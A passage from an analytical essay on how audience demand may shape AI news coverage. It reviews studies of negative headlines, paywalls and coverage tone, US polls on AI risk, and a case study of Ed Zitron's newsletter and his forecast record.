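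A later experiment gives a more favourable picture of readers. According to Capozza and colleagues, two of whom also ran the newsletter experiments, researchers built a news app that let people change how it presented each story. The most popular option by far was "Facts Only", which removed opinion. Far fewer people asked for a version that matched their politics. Capozza and colleagues take this as a sign that many people choose like-minded outlets mainly because they trust them. This does not fit well with the Boston Herald results, where people put up with an outlet they had just rated as less accurate. One possible explanation is that people choose differently when they design their own news than when they judge an existing newspaper.

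### What draws clicks

The best evidence on whether negative headlines attract clicks comes from Upworthy, a website known for viral stories, which tested its headlines by showing different versions to different visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used these tests to measure the effect of negative words. PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests* reports 22,743 tests between January 2013 and April 2015. Each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, so a headline that would have drawn 1,000 clicks would draw about 1,023. The competing headlines led to the same story, so the wording must have made the difference. The effect is small for one headline but could matter to an editor who writes thousands.

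Matias, Munger and colleagues warned in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* that Upworthy may not have randomized headlines properly in 7,004 tests, 22% of the full archive. According to the Upworthy Archive (2024), seven research teams that had published findings based on the data repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

Paying journalists for attention also changes what they write. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berger offered German journalists money for attracting readers. The journalists wrote more negative and emotional headlines, which drew more attention but left readers knowing less. In Kenya, Balbuzanov and colleagues compared journalists paid by the click with others paid by the article. Those paid by the click produced less local news and more eye-catching political stories, and used less positive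 language.

An experiment by Serra-Garcia comes closest to coverage of AI research. She asked American freelancers to summarise scientific studies and rewarded some of them for attracting attention. Those freelancers' summaries drew more clicks but contained less information. Much writing about AI labs also summarises a technical paper or a company's results for people who will never read the original. The experiment shows that writers can slant their work toward what attracts attention even when readers have no political side to defend.

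Clicks are a poor guide to what readers would choose on reflection. In the news app, people almost never asked for a more negative version of a story. Capozza and colleagues also cite the 2026 Digital News Report, a survey of 48 markets in which about four in ten people said they often or sometimes avoid the news. Those who avoid it were especially likely to complain that the news was negative and repetitive.

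### What people pay for

The articles that attract the most attention are often not the ones that sell subscriptions. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller followed 119,913 registered readers of a leading European newspaper for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. They used a language model to find articles written in "us-versus-them" terms, which made up about 5% of the total. People who like such articles may differ from other readers, so the researchers looked for changes in reading that the readers had not caused.

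Such changes came partly from what the newspaper published. People tended to read more confrontational articles in weeks when the newspaper ran more of them on topics they usually followed. Each additional article raised time spent on the site by about 11.6%, which was only just statistically significant by the usual test, and had no detectable effect on subscriptions. Readers opened more articles but did not clearly spend longer on each one or visit on more days.

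The other source was a national election, which made political news more interesting to readers at home than to those in a neighbouring country with the same language. During the election and the week after it, reading additional confrontational articles made people less likely to subscribe and, on weaker evidence, more likely to cancel. Each additional article cut the weekly chance of subscribing by an estimated 1.6 percentage points. This estimate describes the people whose reading the election changed. It cannot apply to the typical reader, because the average weekly chance of subscribing was only 0.63%. Spread over all readers in the home country, the implied fall was about 0.24 percentage points.

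An editor would probably not notice this loss. In the newspaper's raw figures, people who clicked on more confrontational articles were also more likely to subscribe, perhaps because keen readers both click and subscribe more. Yan and Miller found the loss only after separating the effect of the articles from the habits of their readers. A newsletter writer who sees a surge in sign-ups after an angry post faces the same problem with far less data.

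*What do news readers want?* (Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman, 2026) uses even more detailed records, covering 605 million article visits to a newspaper in a large American city between 2020 and 2023. Non-subscribers could read two to four articles before a paywall stopped them, but the newspaper never told them the limit, so two people with similar reading habits might reach the paywall at different articles, partly by luck. Across about 55 million encounters with the paywall, the researchers compared how often people subscribed when different kinds of article were behind it.

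Syndicated advice columns drew the most visits, but readers were more likely to subscribe when the paywall blocked an article about public health, the economy or local politics. Readers would pay roughly twice as much for the average article by the local news team as for one by the entertainment team. Very popular articles tended to attract casual visitors, who were unlikely to pay. The pandemic probably inflated the value of health coverage, but health coverage alone does not explain the broader difference between what readers click on and what they pay for.

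Martin and colleagues then calculated how the newspaper should divide its reporters among subjects. To maximise visits, it would expand entertainment and cut local news and business. To maximise subscription income, it would expand local news and cut entertainment. But even in the best-performing teams, another reporter would cost more than the extra digital subscriptions would bring in. The researchers estimated that one more investigative article a year would need a subsidy of about $11,000 at first, rising as the newspaper produced more. Readers' willingness to pay may therefore improve the choice of subjects without covering the cost of reporting on them, a shortfall that donors and owners could fund.

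Charging readers does not guarantee more of the reporting they value enough to pay for. The University of Michigan's *Study: Paywalls influence newspaper coverage* (2025) describes research on 17 regional newspapers that introduced paywalls between 2006 and 2022. On average, their local coverage fell by 5.1%, and by 12.8% in smaller markets. Soft news, such as entertainment and sport, fell by only 2.2%. Newspapers often introduced paywalls as their advertising income collapsed, so shrinking budgets may explain some of the decline.

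### What must hold for AI

The political findings apply to AI only if readers have firm views about it and can recognise which side an article favours. Participants in the Boston Herald experiments met both conditions, because they knew their party and the researchers showed them the figure that the newspaper had left out. Someone reading about an AI lab's latest safety test usually sees only the article. People are also divided into three camps on AI instead of two parties, which makes it harder to tell whom an article favours.

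Views about AI must also affect which outlets people choose. This condition probably doesn't hold for a general newspaper, where AI is one subject among many. Among the more engaged readers of the city newspaper that Martin and colleagues studied, about 95% of a subscription's value came from access to everything the paper published, not from the article behind the paywall. A reader is unlikely to cancel over one AI article they dislike. The condition is much easier to meet for a newsletter or podcast entirely about AI, but none of these studies covers such an outlet. They also provide little evidence on how writers who work alone, with no editor or owner, respond to subscribers.

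The headline results apply to AI coverage only if people respond to negative words about AI as Upworthy's visitors did to negative words about other subjects more than a decade ago. Even if they do, negativity doesn't favour one camp. "AI could escape human control" and "The AI boom is about to collapse" are both bad news, and someone promoting AI can write an equally gloomy headline about falling behind China. A preference for bad news might therefore explain why coverage is alarming, but not which threat an outlet chooses to emphasise.

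How much readers value accuracy may also differ. In the Boston Herald experiments, accuracy mattered about as much as agreement, even though most people can do little with political news except vote. Investors and others who act on news about AI might therefore tolerate less slant. Researchers could test this by adapting the same design. They would show people two findings from an AI lab's report, one reassuring and one worrying, tell them that an outlet had published only one, and see who still signs up.

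## What AI coverage says and what the public believes

If outlets slant AI coverage toward their readers' beliefs, the tone of the coverage should roughly follow public opinion. Pollsters have often found that most Americans are worried about AI. The coverage is harder to summarise. Researchers have counted the benefits and risks mentioned, and the sources quoted, in thousands of news articles. Some scholars conclude that journalists pass on the industry's promises, while other writers accuse them of spreading panic.

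### Benefits, costs and sources

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three graduate students judged whether each article emphasized AI's benefits, such as economic gains, more than its costs, such as bias and technical failures, or the reverse. Benefits received more emphasis in 46% of the articles, and costs in 37%.

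| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |

The Journal supplied almost half of the articles. Without it, costs outweigh benefits in 46% of articles and benefits outweigh costs in 34%, so the overall lean toward benefits came from a single business newspaper. Audience demand could explain the Journal's lean, since people who run or invest in companies want to know what AI can do for a business. The paper's routine coverage of product launches could also explain it, since that would produce positive articles even if readers had no view of AI.

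Tone varied even more with who was quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, either company staff or university researchers building it, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. Reporters' dependence on companies for access might explain the gap, but journalists also choose sources to suit the story. A report on a product launch will quote the company, while a report on a wrongful arrest may not.

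Relying on company sources did not determine an article's tone, either. Among articles that quoted only interested parties, 38% of those in the Times still stressed costs, because its journalists added their own criticism, compared with 7% of those in the Journal. These percentages are rough, since the whole sample included only 52 such articles.

Vicsek and colleagues found boosters' grand promises in only a few of these newspapers' articles, usually in a sentence or two linked to someone in the industry. Warnings of severe harm were also rare. Five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Sceptics' complaints were more common than either. Articles more often expressed disappointment with AI, and 53% mentioned its shortcomings.

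Other research from before ChatGPT found that industry had a stronger influence on coverage. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which Nielsen wrote as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, summarises this research. In British coverage the institute examined in 2018, nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. Canadian researchers reached a similar conclusion about coverage in their own country, and a review of 30 studies from various countries found "largely positive evaluations" of AI.

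Commercial pressure and company access can also work together. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) describes research by Chen and colleagues on Chinese coverage of ChatGPT, which was enthusiastic and often sensational even though few people in China could use the product. Outlets that depended on the market did the most to spread the enthusiasm, by repeatedly quoting technology companies and their executives. Audience demand and company influence both encouraged this coverage, so a study of the articles alone cannot show how much each contributed.

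### Coverage after ChatGPT

For the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI coverage from before and after ChatGPT's release, between June 2020 and September 2023, in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. They found less simple hype than they had been led to expect. The coverage repeatedly reflected a belief they call "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI will certainly change society but nobody knows how. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

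This finding complicates the contrast between promotion and alarm. A journalist who likens AI to nuclear weapons and one who likens it to electricity disagree about whether to be afraid, but both assume that AI will transform society. Magalhães argues that journalists who treated AI as inevitable served the interests of big technology companies and should have given more space to people who want to resist it. Whether treating AI as inevitable counts as slant depends on which part of the assumption is in dispute. AI's growing abilities have made large effects look more likely than they did in 2023, but how companies introduce the technology is still a political choice.

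The largest of these studies looks only at harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI from news sites in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that described effects of AI, summarise any negative ones and sort them into seven categories of risk. They checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with the model's results. The model found at least one harm in 12,385 articles, about 40% of the total.

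The harms journalists reported varied by country. Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but 25.1% of the Israeli ones. American outlets reported malicious misuse of AI least often, in 31.1% of articles, and Australian outlets most often, in 38.6%.

Allaham and colleagues compared US outlets by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each kind of risk at outlets rated "left" and "right", leaving out outlets nearer the centre.

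| Risk | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets reported discrimination more often than left-leaning ones, but the two sides reported different kinds. The right complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's training data favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. They also differed on misuse, with the right fearing that the government would "make AI woke" and the left fearing that someone would use AI to spread far-right ideas on social media.

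Of the research on AI coverage described here, this study comes closest to the pattern that demand-driven slant would produce. The two groups of outlets cast opposite villains in their coverage of the same technology, and each group's villain was one its readers probably already disliked. However, reporters and owners who shared their readers' politics would have produced the same articles, and the study doesn't measure readers' beliefs. The right-leaning group is also small, at about 460 articles. Paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from collecting more than 80% of the articles they had identified, so their sample is weak evidence about outlets that depend on subscriptions.

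The study also cannot show how much of the coverage was about catastrophe, because one of its categories covers both AI that fails and AI that is dangerously capable. In that category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-leaning outlets about extinction or the loss of human control.

### Why some find promotion and others find panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, is the best-known advocate of the view that the media have spread panic about AI. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that frightening rhetoric pushes politicians toward rules that would stifle useful innovation, and that extinction "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed". They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly. The report comes from the Abundance Institute,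 an advocacy group where Barkley was director of public policy. Thierer worked at the R Street Institute, a policy organisation.

The report's evidence consists of selected examples. Time teased its June 2023 cover story with "THE END OF HUMANITY", and the New York Times ran an essay under the line "If we don't master A.I., it will master us." The report also quotes essays by people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in Time for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. These examples show that prestigious outlets gave prominent space to warnings of catastrophe, but not how common such articles were or whether reporters shared the essayists' views.

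The content analyses have the opposite weakness. They count a magazine cover and a routine product announcement equally, although far more people see the cover. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite Kevin Roose's column about his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer described the column as one of the most-read stories in the history of the New York Times. If frightening articles draw many more readers than routine ones, what people typically read could be alarming even if the average article is upbeat. No study described here weights articles by readership.

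Some articles about AI both rely on industry sources and frighten people. An example would be a news report on the May 2023 statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company chiefs, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics of the industry would call such a report criti-hype, meaning criticism that accepts and spreads a company's claims about how powerful its product is. However, an executive who warns of disaster may also believe the warning.

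The studies also cover different periods. Much of the evidence for industry-led coverage predates ChatGPT, while Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concentrate on 2023 and early 2024. Vicsek and colleagues cite studies suggesting that journalists emphasized risks more after ChatGPT appeared, and one that found coverage was still mostly positive.

The narrower claim that extinction gets most of the attention is false for the articles Allaham and colleagues could collect. Their category that includes extinction appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, compared with 37.3% for social, economic and environmental harm and 31.1% for misuse. Even if every article in that category had been about extinction, it would have been well behind both. For the period up to 2024, the evidence therefore seems to better support Nielsen's conclusion that, although sensational articles about killer robots exist, journalists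 more often follow the industry's lead.

Coverage may have changed since then. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press article from October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote that the danger of AI escaping human control, "once the stuff of science fiction", was becoming a more pressing concern, and that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown. An alarming article in 2026 may simply reflect what AI industry leaders are telling reporters.

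### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted on 24–28 September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important.

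The poll followed a wave of news about AI risk in September, but its main result was not new. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share at 63% in February. Unlike this poll, Pew's offered "not sure" as an answer, so the comparison could hide a small change. Even so, September's news is unlikely to have created the majority.

The most alarming result comes from a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The poll did not ask how likely they thought the threat was. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction could reasonably be very concerned, and the phrase "could potentially" makes it easy to express concern. In Quinnipiac's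 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill observed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from that year to test how much wording matters. It excludes polls of people who had volunteered for online panels, which can be badly biased. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac offered a starker choice in March, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good. When Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society, 17% called it extremely bad and 2% extremely good. The size of the positive minority depended heavily on whether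 people could choose a middle answer, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

Americans can worry about AI without being hostile to it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it and were optimistic about scientific advances. News outlets can obscure such distinctions. On 16 September 2026, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, the technology site Futurism covered a Politico poll, probably the same one, under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), although people can see a moderate risk in AI without being terrified of it.

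Democrats and Republicans may be drifting apart on AI, which would make the research on political slant more relevant to it. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%. YouGov recruits its panel differently, so part of the increase in the gap could come from that difference in method. But Pew's June survey also found more concern among Democrats than Republicans, by 56% to 49%.

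### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Some critics believe that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, made this case: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already thought that stories about superintelligence were easy to tell and might draw attention away from more pressing problems.

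Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, assigning each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines and opening passages about either extinction from AI, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

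Participants who had read about extinction then rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points.

One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact present harms would have if they occurred 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose slightly, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

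Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them. Hoes does not seem to have wanted to vindicate people who warn about AI risk. Her post announcing the paper called the threat "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the post and objects to that phrase, but accepts the finding.

The experiments tested individuals who read a few headlines and responded straight away. The ratings also let participants report worry about every risk at once, whereas a newspaper has limited space and a legislature limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that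 influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several further steps that an institutional version of the argument needs. In one version, talk of extinction inflates excitement and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper responds that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and that more investment would not necessarily make people neglect present harms. It does concede that executives who resist regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves could divert attention.

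A writer who wants a large audience may have little reason to concentrate on extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and concluded that job losses, damaged relationships and mental health problems raised concern more effectively than extinction did. Several of the researchers worked for advocacy organisations that wanted to know how to mobilise the public, so they had reason to want a usable answer, but no obvious reason to prefer this one. If they are right, a general outlet that catered to its readers' fears would write mostly about work and family, and articles about extinction would suit a smaller audience that already takes it seriously.

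### Which came first

When the public worries about AI and the press reports its dangers, the news could have changed people's minds, or editors could have given worried readers what they wanted. The public and the press could also both be reacting to the technology. The results that Pew Research Center (2026) has published since 2021 illustrate how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
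|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern occurred between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, newspapers published far more about AI, and scientists and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction. The survey cannot separate the effects of these influences. Concern has barely changed since then, despite three more years of news.

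People's experience with AI is a strong alternative to news coverage as an explanation for their views of it. Gallup (2026) reported that familiarity with AI and negative views of it had risen together in every age group. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in one year, even though young people have taken up the technology. They may be reacting to their job prospects. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of all adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

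The experiments show that headlines can change what people believe about AI, at least briefly, but not that headlines caused a 14-point rise across the country, since nobody randomly assigned people to read the news in 2023. None of the AI research described here has an equivalent of the cable line-up that helped researchers isolate the influence of Fox News.

Coverage did not always match public opinion. In late 2021, twice as many Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI as felt the reverse, yet the Wall Street Journal was publishing twice as many articles that stressed AI's benefits as articles that stressed its costs. This counts against the idea that newspapers simply follow national opinion, but it is consistent with demand-driven slant, because editors have reason to please their own readers, and business readers may have been more hopeful than the country as a whole.

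### What people get wrong

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues wrote that claims about extinction were probably distorting public understanding. Testing this would require measuring what people understand about AI, which most surveys don't do. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March how much they felt they knew about AI. Fourteen per cent said a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. People often misjudge their own knowledge, so these answers don't show how much they get wrong.

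The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed adults about AI "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots present as fact. This survey came closer to testing understanding, although it too examined perceptions. Hoes and Gilardi did measure belief in falsehoods, but deliberately chose ones unrelated to AI.

The public's mistaken beliefs about AI labs would be fairly easy to measure. A pollster could ask whether a company had released a particular model, or what it had reported about a safety test, and check the answers against the company's own documents. None of the polls described here did this. Beliefs about catastrophe are harder to check because nobody yet knows the right answer, so the finding that 73% of people are concerned about human survival doesn't show whether the news has misled them or informed them well.

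## A sceptic's paid newsletter: Ed Zitron's Where's Your Ed At

An audience's effect on a writer should be easier to see when one person writes for readers who pay directly. Polls and counts of articles cannot show this effect for an individual writer. Ed Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, is a useful case because Zitron is one of the most widely cited AI sceptics, much of his income now depends on his readers, and he has made enough forecasts for other people to check.

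### How a paid newsletter earns its money

A paid newsletter usually starts with a free mailing list. Readers get some posts for free, and the writer hopes a few of them will pay for the rest. The share of readers who pay is the conversion rate, and the share of paying subscribers who cancel each month is the churn rate. Because some subscribers always cancel, the writer needs a steady supply of new free readers, who come from social media, podcast appearances and recommendations in other newsletters.

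Zitron charges $7 a month or $70 a year. In the summer of 2026 he published a free post on most Tuesdays and a paid one on most Fridays, and the free posts advertised the paid ones. Zitron opened one free post that August, *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), by offering paying readers a weekly newsletter of 10,000 to 18,000 words and telling them that their money made the free posts possible.

He also wrote that he had nearly 115,000 subscribers. Earlier in the year, *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, a hostile essay in the online magazine The Argument, gave a reported figure of 80,000. Neither figure separates paying subscribers from free ones, so any estimate of his subscription income has to assume what share of them pay.

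If 5% of 80,000 subscribers paid, all at the annual price, those 4,000 would bring in $280,000 a year before fees and taxes. If Zitron then published a correction his readers hated and a fifth of the paying subscribers cancelled, he would lose $56,000 a year. At the same conversion rate, he would need 16,000 new free readers to replace the 800 who left. With 115,000 subscribers, the same assumptions give an income of $402,500 and a loss of $80,500.

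The 5% and one-fifth figures don't come from Zitron's records. The closest evidence on the one-fifth figure is from the Boston Herald experiments, where slant against people's own side cut sign-ups by between a quarter and a half. But those people were deciding whether to sign up, and existing subscribers may be more tolerant of it.

A correction could still pay in the long run if it made the remaining readers more loyal. Suppose 3% of paying subscribers normally cancel each month and 120 new ones replace them, which keeps the total at 4,000. The correction cuts the total to 3,200, but monthly cancellations then fall to 2% because those who stay trust the newsletter more. If 120 new subscribers still join each month, the total passes 4,000 again after 17 months, and the writer recovers the lost income after about three years. A large newspaper can wait that long more easily than someone who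 lives on the newsletter.

### Audience capture and reader selection

In *The Perils of Audience Capture* (2022), the blogger Gurwinder Bhogal gave the best-known account of audience capture. He described it as the "gradual and unwitting replacement of a person's identity" with one made for the audience. He argued that people learn who they are partly from how others seem to see them. For influencers, those others are thousands of strangers, who react most strongly to outlandish behaviour. Influencers therefore do more of it and become known for it, and eventually anything milder looks fake, even to them.

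Gurwinder's main example is Nicholas Perry, who posted YouTube videos of himself playing the violin and praising veganism. Few people watched. Perry then gave up veganism, citing his health, and began to film himself eating. Viewers dared him to eat more, and he ended up eating the entire menus of fast food restaurants in one sitting. Pressure from his audience can explain why the meals grew, but not why he gave up veganism, because he did that before he had a large audience.

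The essay relies on striking cases that Gurwinder chose, so it can't show how common audience capture is. He thinks he has mostly escaped it by posting open-minded material, which attracts open-minded followers who expect him to stay that way. He used reader selection to choose what kind of pressure he would face.

Selection and capture can also reinforce each other. Suppose a writer puts the chance of a crash in AI companies at 60%, and the people who sign up are always ten points more certain than the writer. If the writer keeps that estimate, readers stay at 70%. If the writer moves halfway toward the readers each year, the estimate rises to 65%, then 70%, then 75%, because each move attracts readers who are more certain still. In both cases, a survey taken after the new readers arrived would find them ten points more certain than the writer, so telling the cases apart would require the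 writer's past estimates.

Audience capture is harder to detect when it stops a writer from changing their mind. A writer who keeps the same view when the evidence changes may fear losing subscribers, or may not find the new evidence convincing.

Research on creators offers some evidence that audiences put pressure on them. *Audience Entanglement*, a study from the business school INSEAD, found that independent creators typically begin with an "oppressive dependence on audience reactions", which some learn to manage by keeping their distance from comments and working out their own standards. The study doesn't show that this pressure changes their opinions. *Audience capture*, an encyclopedia entry, cites research on YouTube by Jurg, Tuters and Picone for the claim that feedback can make political creators more radical.

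*On Audience Capture* (2022), an essay by the Weekly Thing newsletter's writer, explains why its author turned off the report showing which links readers clicked. Even if the writer did not feel influenced by the report, "how could I possibly prove that I wasn't?" Outsiders trying to judge whether Zitron's audience influences him have the same difficulty, with much less information.

### From hobby to business

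Zitron's newsletter started with 300 readers, according to *The Man Calling Bullshit on the AI Boom* (Molloy, 2025). His main job then was public relations. His Scientific American author biography, *Ed Zitron*, describes him as chief executive of EZPR, an agency for technology and business clients. By August 2026, the newsletter and his podcast, Better Offline, had become his business, and he was calling the newsletter a former hobby "on the side of another job I no longer really do".

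Longreads (2025), a site that recommends long articles, introduced Zitron as a publicist with some AI clients. This work has led some critics to doubt that he means what he writes. Guy Kawasaki's *Silicon Valley's Empty Promises and Billion-Dollar Blunders* summarises Zitron's answer, which is that he keeps his own writing separate from client work and takes only clients he respects. Promoting a small company that uses AI is consistent with thinking that OpenAI is overvalued. If anything, AI clients gave him a commercial reason to be gentler with the industry, so they cannot explain why he was harsh.

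Zitron's main argument, made in *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*, is that AI companies sell their services at a loss and will eventually have to raise prices beyond what even large customers can justify. He called generative AI "a kind of software that only loses money". When The Information reported that OpenAI was forecasting revenue of more than $125 billion in 2029, Zitron wrote in *Reality Check* that the story had made him furious. In the same post he called Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, a "nakedly-captured booster", so he too thinks that outside pressure distorts how other people write about AI.

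Zitron's criticism of AI has changed over time. The Argument compared his first articles on AI, from 2024, with those from 2026. In 2024 he quoted companies that told investors they had earned nothing from AI, and he pointed out that the products would have to improve greatly to justify their cost. In 2026 he wrote much more about fraud. After OpenAI announced revenue of $2 billion a month, he wrote, "While I don't have proof, I would bet" that the figure counted free use of its services as if someone had paid for it. The Argument noted that reporting revenue this way would be a crime, and took the shift to fraud as a sign that Zitron could no longer make the economic case.

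### Checking the forecasts

In late summer 2026 the programmer and blogger Dan Luu checked how Zitron's old forecasts had turned out. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, he concluded that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything". The table gives four of the claims. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of commentary on the dispute, quotes the last two from Luu's list.

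| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for Gemini, its AI model, is absurd | Gemini had 750 million users by the end of 2025 |
| Nobody would plausibly pay $10 billion for Cursor, a coding tool | SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in 2026 |
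| The AI bubble will pop "no later than Q2 2026" | In November 2026 Zitron wrote that it had yet to burst |

The claim about Meta was part of a larger theory that Meta, Google and Microsoft had run out of ways to grow and were forcing AI into their products out of desperation. Luu compared this with the companies' accounts. In 2025 revenue grew by 15% at Google's parent company and by 17% at Microsoft. Zitron's evidence that Facebook was shrinking was an outside firm's estimate of its traffic, which Luu considers unreliable and which conflicted with most other estimates. Meta's operating profit, however, grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026, a third as fast as its revenue, so its costs were rising quickly. That would support a complaint about overspending, but not the claim that Meta was dying.

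Zitron was extremely confident that Google would miss its target of 500 million Gemini users. He wrote that the target was so unrealistic that "someone at Google should have been fired", and named its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google passed the target early. Willison, a programmer who writes a popular blog about AI, quotes the company's report for the third quarter of 2025, which gave more than 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app. These are Google's own counts of its own product, but Luu points out that Zitron could hardly object to them on that ground. Zitron had also argued that Google was pushing AI on people everywhere it could, which should make 500 million users easy to reach.

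Zitron's forecast about Cursor was more reasonable than the table makes it look. In March 2026, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in Fortune magazine, in *Cursor's crossroads*, that competition from Anthropic and OpenAI could bring the company "to a crashing halt". Three months later, The Information reported that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor, in the largest purchase ever of a venture-backed start-up. Many people had doubted Cursor's future, but Zitron's mistake was to predict a maximum price for it that was a sixth of what SpaceX agreed to pay.

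Luu also describes errors that the journalist Timothy B. Lee found in Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's revenue. Zitron had added up reported figures in a spreadsheet and got $3.6 billion for 2025, which seemed too low to match the company's statements. Lee found that the spreadsheet left out 1–10 February and counted 1–10 March twice. It also treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one and omitted the rest of October. The first two mistakes roughly cancel out, but the others remove about six weeks from late in the year, when a fast-growing company earns most. Correcting the dates removes the discrepancy with the company's statements.

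Juho Snellman, a commenter whom Luu quotes, thinks the bias in Zitron's errors shows "intentional deception". The spreadsheet is poor evidence for that, because someone trying to make Anthropic's revenue look small would not count ten days in March twice. Carelessness explains the errors better, perhaps combined with a willingness to stop checking once the answer looked right. Zitron says he takes "great pains to know subjects well".

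### How far to trust the check

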